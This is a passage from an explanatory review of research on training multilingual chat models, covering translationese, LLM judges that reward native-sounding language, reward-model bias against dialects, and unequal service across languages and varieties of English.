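The first two started from a version that had been further trained extensively on Norwegian text. One learned the chat format from 1,000 English conversations and was then trained by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers. The other was trained to imitate answers that a strong translation system had translated from English. The third was Mistral's own chat model, which also judged answers during the reinforcement learning. It graded them for qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not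 fluency, and could consult an English reference answer.

Five native speakers compared the fluency of the models' answers to 100 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the model in each row won against the model in each column, with ties counting as half a win.

| | Trained on its own answers | Trained on translations | Mistral's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own answers | – | 67.5 | 91.8 |
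| Trained on translations | 32.5 | – | 87.5 |
| Mistral's chat model | 8.2 | 12.5 | – |

The model trained on its own answers was far more fluent than its judge. It was also more fluent than the model trained on translations, but by a smaller margin, and the annotators rated the two as equally fluent in a third of comparisons. Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional traces of translation.

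This kind of training is called on-policy because the model learns only from answers it has just written. The judge can make some of those answers more likely, but it adds no wording. Imitation, by contrast, trains the model on wording from elsewhere, including every awkward phrase the translator produced. Even a small amount of translated text lowered the final model's automatic fluency score, which fell from 94.2 to 91.0 when the researchers translated the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian before the first stage.

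They also repeated the reinforcement learning with eight different judges. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but every trained model scored between 92.1 and 94.2, and the correlation between judge and model scores was only 0.07.

The automatic scorer is itself a Bradley–Terry reward model, deliberately trained to prefer corrected sentences to learners' versions and original sentences to back-translated ones. It agreed with the native speakers on 85.5 percent of the pairs where they had a clear preference. But it was built from the same Norwegian model as the policy models and may favour their style, so the human comparison is stronger evidence.

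Samuel and colleagues measured how well the judges write Norwegian, not which of two equally good answers they would choose, and a judge that writes clumsy Norwegian doesn't necessarily prefer it. The experiment therefore does not establish that on-policy training can withstand a strong preference for translated style. It suggests that these judges had no such preference, or that the model produced too little translated wording for a preference to matter.

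Many languages also lack a fluent model to start from. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* found that small models often assign higher probability to translated Swedish than to natural Swedish. A policy model with this preference would produce plenty of wording that reads like a translation, which a biased evaluator would then reward.

### Judges that reward native-sounding answers

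A developer can also reward native-sounding language directly. Whitehouse and colleagues did this with the judge they had trained on native speakers' ratings. A small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts. The judge graded the answers in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average grade.

Native speakers of ten widely used languages then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the new answers in 55.7 percent of comparisons and the old ones in 35.2 percent. Their average rating on the 1-to-5 scale rose by 0.36, from 3.31 to 3.67. Scores from a different LLM judge, trained on the same human ratings, rose by 0.86 in these languages, overstating the improvement by 0.5 points. The paper's introduction gives the overstatement as 0.6.

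So the training helped, but a developer who relied on the judge would think it had helped more than twice as much as it did. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges reward exaggerated imitations of native speech, such as answers packed with local expressions. Over-optimisation would have a similar effect, since evaluators with similar preferences would give high scores to the same excesses. Asking the human raters to mark expressions that sound overdone would help test the first explanation.

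Training a model with a judge can also damage skills the training was not meant to affect. In a later round of training, Raj and colleagues rewarded a model using a judge they had trained mostly on Indian-language preferences. Within 20 steps, the model's F1 score on the Indian-language passage test fell from 50.4 to 17.7. Its scores on two tests of following instructions in those languages changed much less; one rose and the other fell by about 4 points. The passage test requires answers of a few words copied from the text, but the model's answers had become much longer. The researchers suggest that the judge scored full explanations higher than short quotations, but they did not measure this. Training the model to imitate its earlier version raised the F1 score to 47.1.

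### Steering models away from translated answers

Before these experiments, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, 2024) tried to reduce translationese through preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages and collected two answers to each. One model answered in English, and a translation system translated its answer into the target language. A second model, with better multilingual training, answered directly in that language. A reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91 percent of pairs.

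That figure does not prove that the reward model scored the translations lower because they were translated, since the direct answers came from a stronger multilingual model and the translator may have added errors. But the direct answers nearly always ranked higher, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to avoid features typical of translated text, whatever the reason for the ranking.

Dang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model covering 23 languages in two ways. DPO used the fixed preference pairs, while an on-policy method used the reward model to score new answers that the model wrote during training. The best on-policy run beat the original model in 54.4 percent of comparisons and lost in 35.8 percent. The best DPO run won 50.2 percent and lost 39.0 percent.

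The result fits the Norwegian evidence for on-policy training, but GPT-4 Turbo judged overall quality, and nobody measured translationese in the trained models. The on-policy run with the most data also got markedly worse after half a pass through the prompts, which Dang and colleagues think may be due to over-optimisation.

Later work suggests that wording is only part of the problem with translated data. Mora and colleagues also trained a model with prompts that were both more natural and adapted to local culture. On a multilingual knowledge test, accuracy was 52.5 percent with the translated prompts, 53.1 percent with the natural ones and 57.9 percent with the culturally adapted ones. Natural wording mattered more for creative writing.

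### Do some users get worse service?

Chat training can improve accuracy for every group of speakers and still widen the gap between them. Ryan and colleagues gave language models transcripts of a game in which American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English describe a secret word, and had the models guess the word. Before chat training, the models guessed correctly about 5 to 8 percent of the time, with differences of about one percentage point between the groups. Afterwards, the difference was as large as 17.1 points. In one model, accuracy rose by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English.

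These gains came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The preference training that followed changed the results much less, so biased rewards cannot be the main cause of the gap. Fine-tuning may also have exposed an existing weakness rather than created one, because a model that almost never guesses the word has little room to do worse for one group than another. The groups also played different games, and some clues may have been harder. All the models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the gap may be different today.

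The effect on other languages depended on the training data. Two chat models whose data included some non-English text became better at finding answers in most of nine languages. Another, whose data was 99.9 percent English, became significantly worse in six of the nine.

Less accurate rewards could widen such gaps. Suppose a system writes two answers and shows the user the one its reward model scores higher. If the reward model is 4 percentage points less accurate in a dialect, 4 more users in every 100 will see the worse answer. Researchers have measured a loss of about that size on text converted into African American Language by rules, but the harm to users is an inference from that result.

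Zhou and colleagues found that the share of answers passing a single cut-off score differs widely between languages. Such a filter would protect some users less than others if it screened a chatbot's replies. If it were used to select training data, the model would get more text in the favoured languages, but of lower quality. Both outcomes are likely, but the evidence consists of scores for existing answers, not tests of models trained on filtered data or complaints from users.

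Safety training worsens a model's answers more in some languages than in others, according to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026). An LLM judge compared the answers, so its own language bias could have affected this result. The researchers therefore translated every answer into English and had the judge compare them again. This removes differences in language, but the judge may also treat machine-translated text differently.

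### One standard or many?

Rewards can also push every answer towards one way of writing. The 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored text converted by rules into African American Language below mainstream English, even when the prompt stayed the same. A policy model that sometimes answered in such language would learn to stop. This too is an inference, since the study did not train a policy model. However, most of the reward models scored human-written dialect higher than mainstream English.

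On-policy training can't teach a model a dialect it never writes. The Norwegian model stayed fluent because it could learn only from its own answers, which were already fluent. By the same logic, if a model always answers in mainstream English, even a perfectly fair evaluator has no dialect answers to reward. Teaching the model the dialect would require examples written by speakers.

Whether a model should learn to answer in dialect depends on what its users want. Many want idiomatic, standard prose. The Norwegian annotators clearly preferred it. So did readers in a small follow-up by Ferstler and colleagues, in which five native speakers read translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They strongly preferred the human translations, and four of the five could tell which version was machine-translated. Learners may also want reliable examples of the standard language,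 and someone who asks in dialect for help with a job application may still want the letter in standard English.

Other users want a chatbot to respect the way they speak. Whitehouse and colleagues argue that native-like language is a range of styles that depends on who is talking to whom, so they had people from each region rate the answers in their own variety. A reward based on one national standard would penalize expressions that are normal elsewhere.

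These wishes conflict less than they seem to. Hardly anyone wants stilted translations, and a Mexican reader can want prose that is both idiomatic and Mexican. No one benefits when a model misunderstands a question because of its dialect. People disagree mainly about the style of the reply, and one solution is to let users choose it.

For that to work, models have to detect the user's choice of language. Raj and colleagues found that 20 steps of training raised the share of answers in Hindi script from 38.4 to 90.5 percent when the prompt explicitly asked for Hindi. When the prompt only implied the language, the share stayed near zero. For the same reason, a user who writes in a dialect without asking for a reply in it may not get one. Rewarding local language more strongly can also make models overuse it. When Raj and colleagues trained a model only on Indian-language data with a reward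 for Indian scripts, it began to answer English questions in those scripts too.
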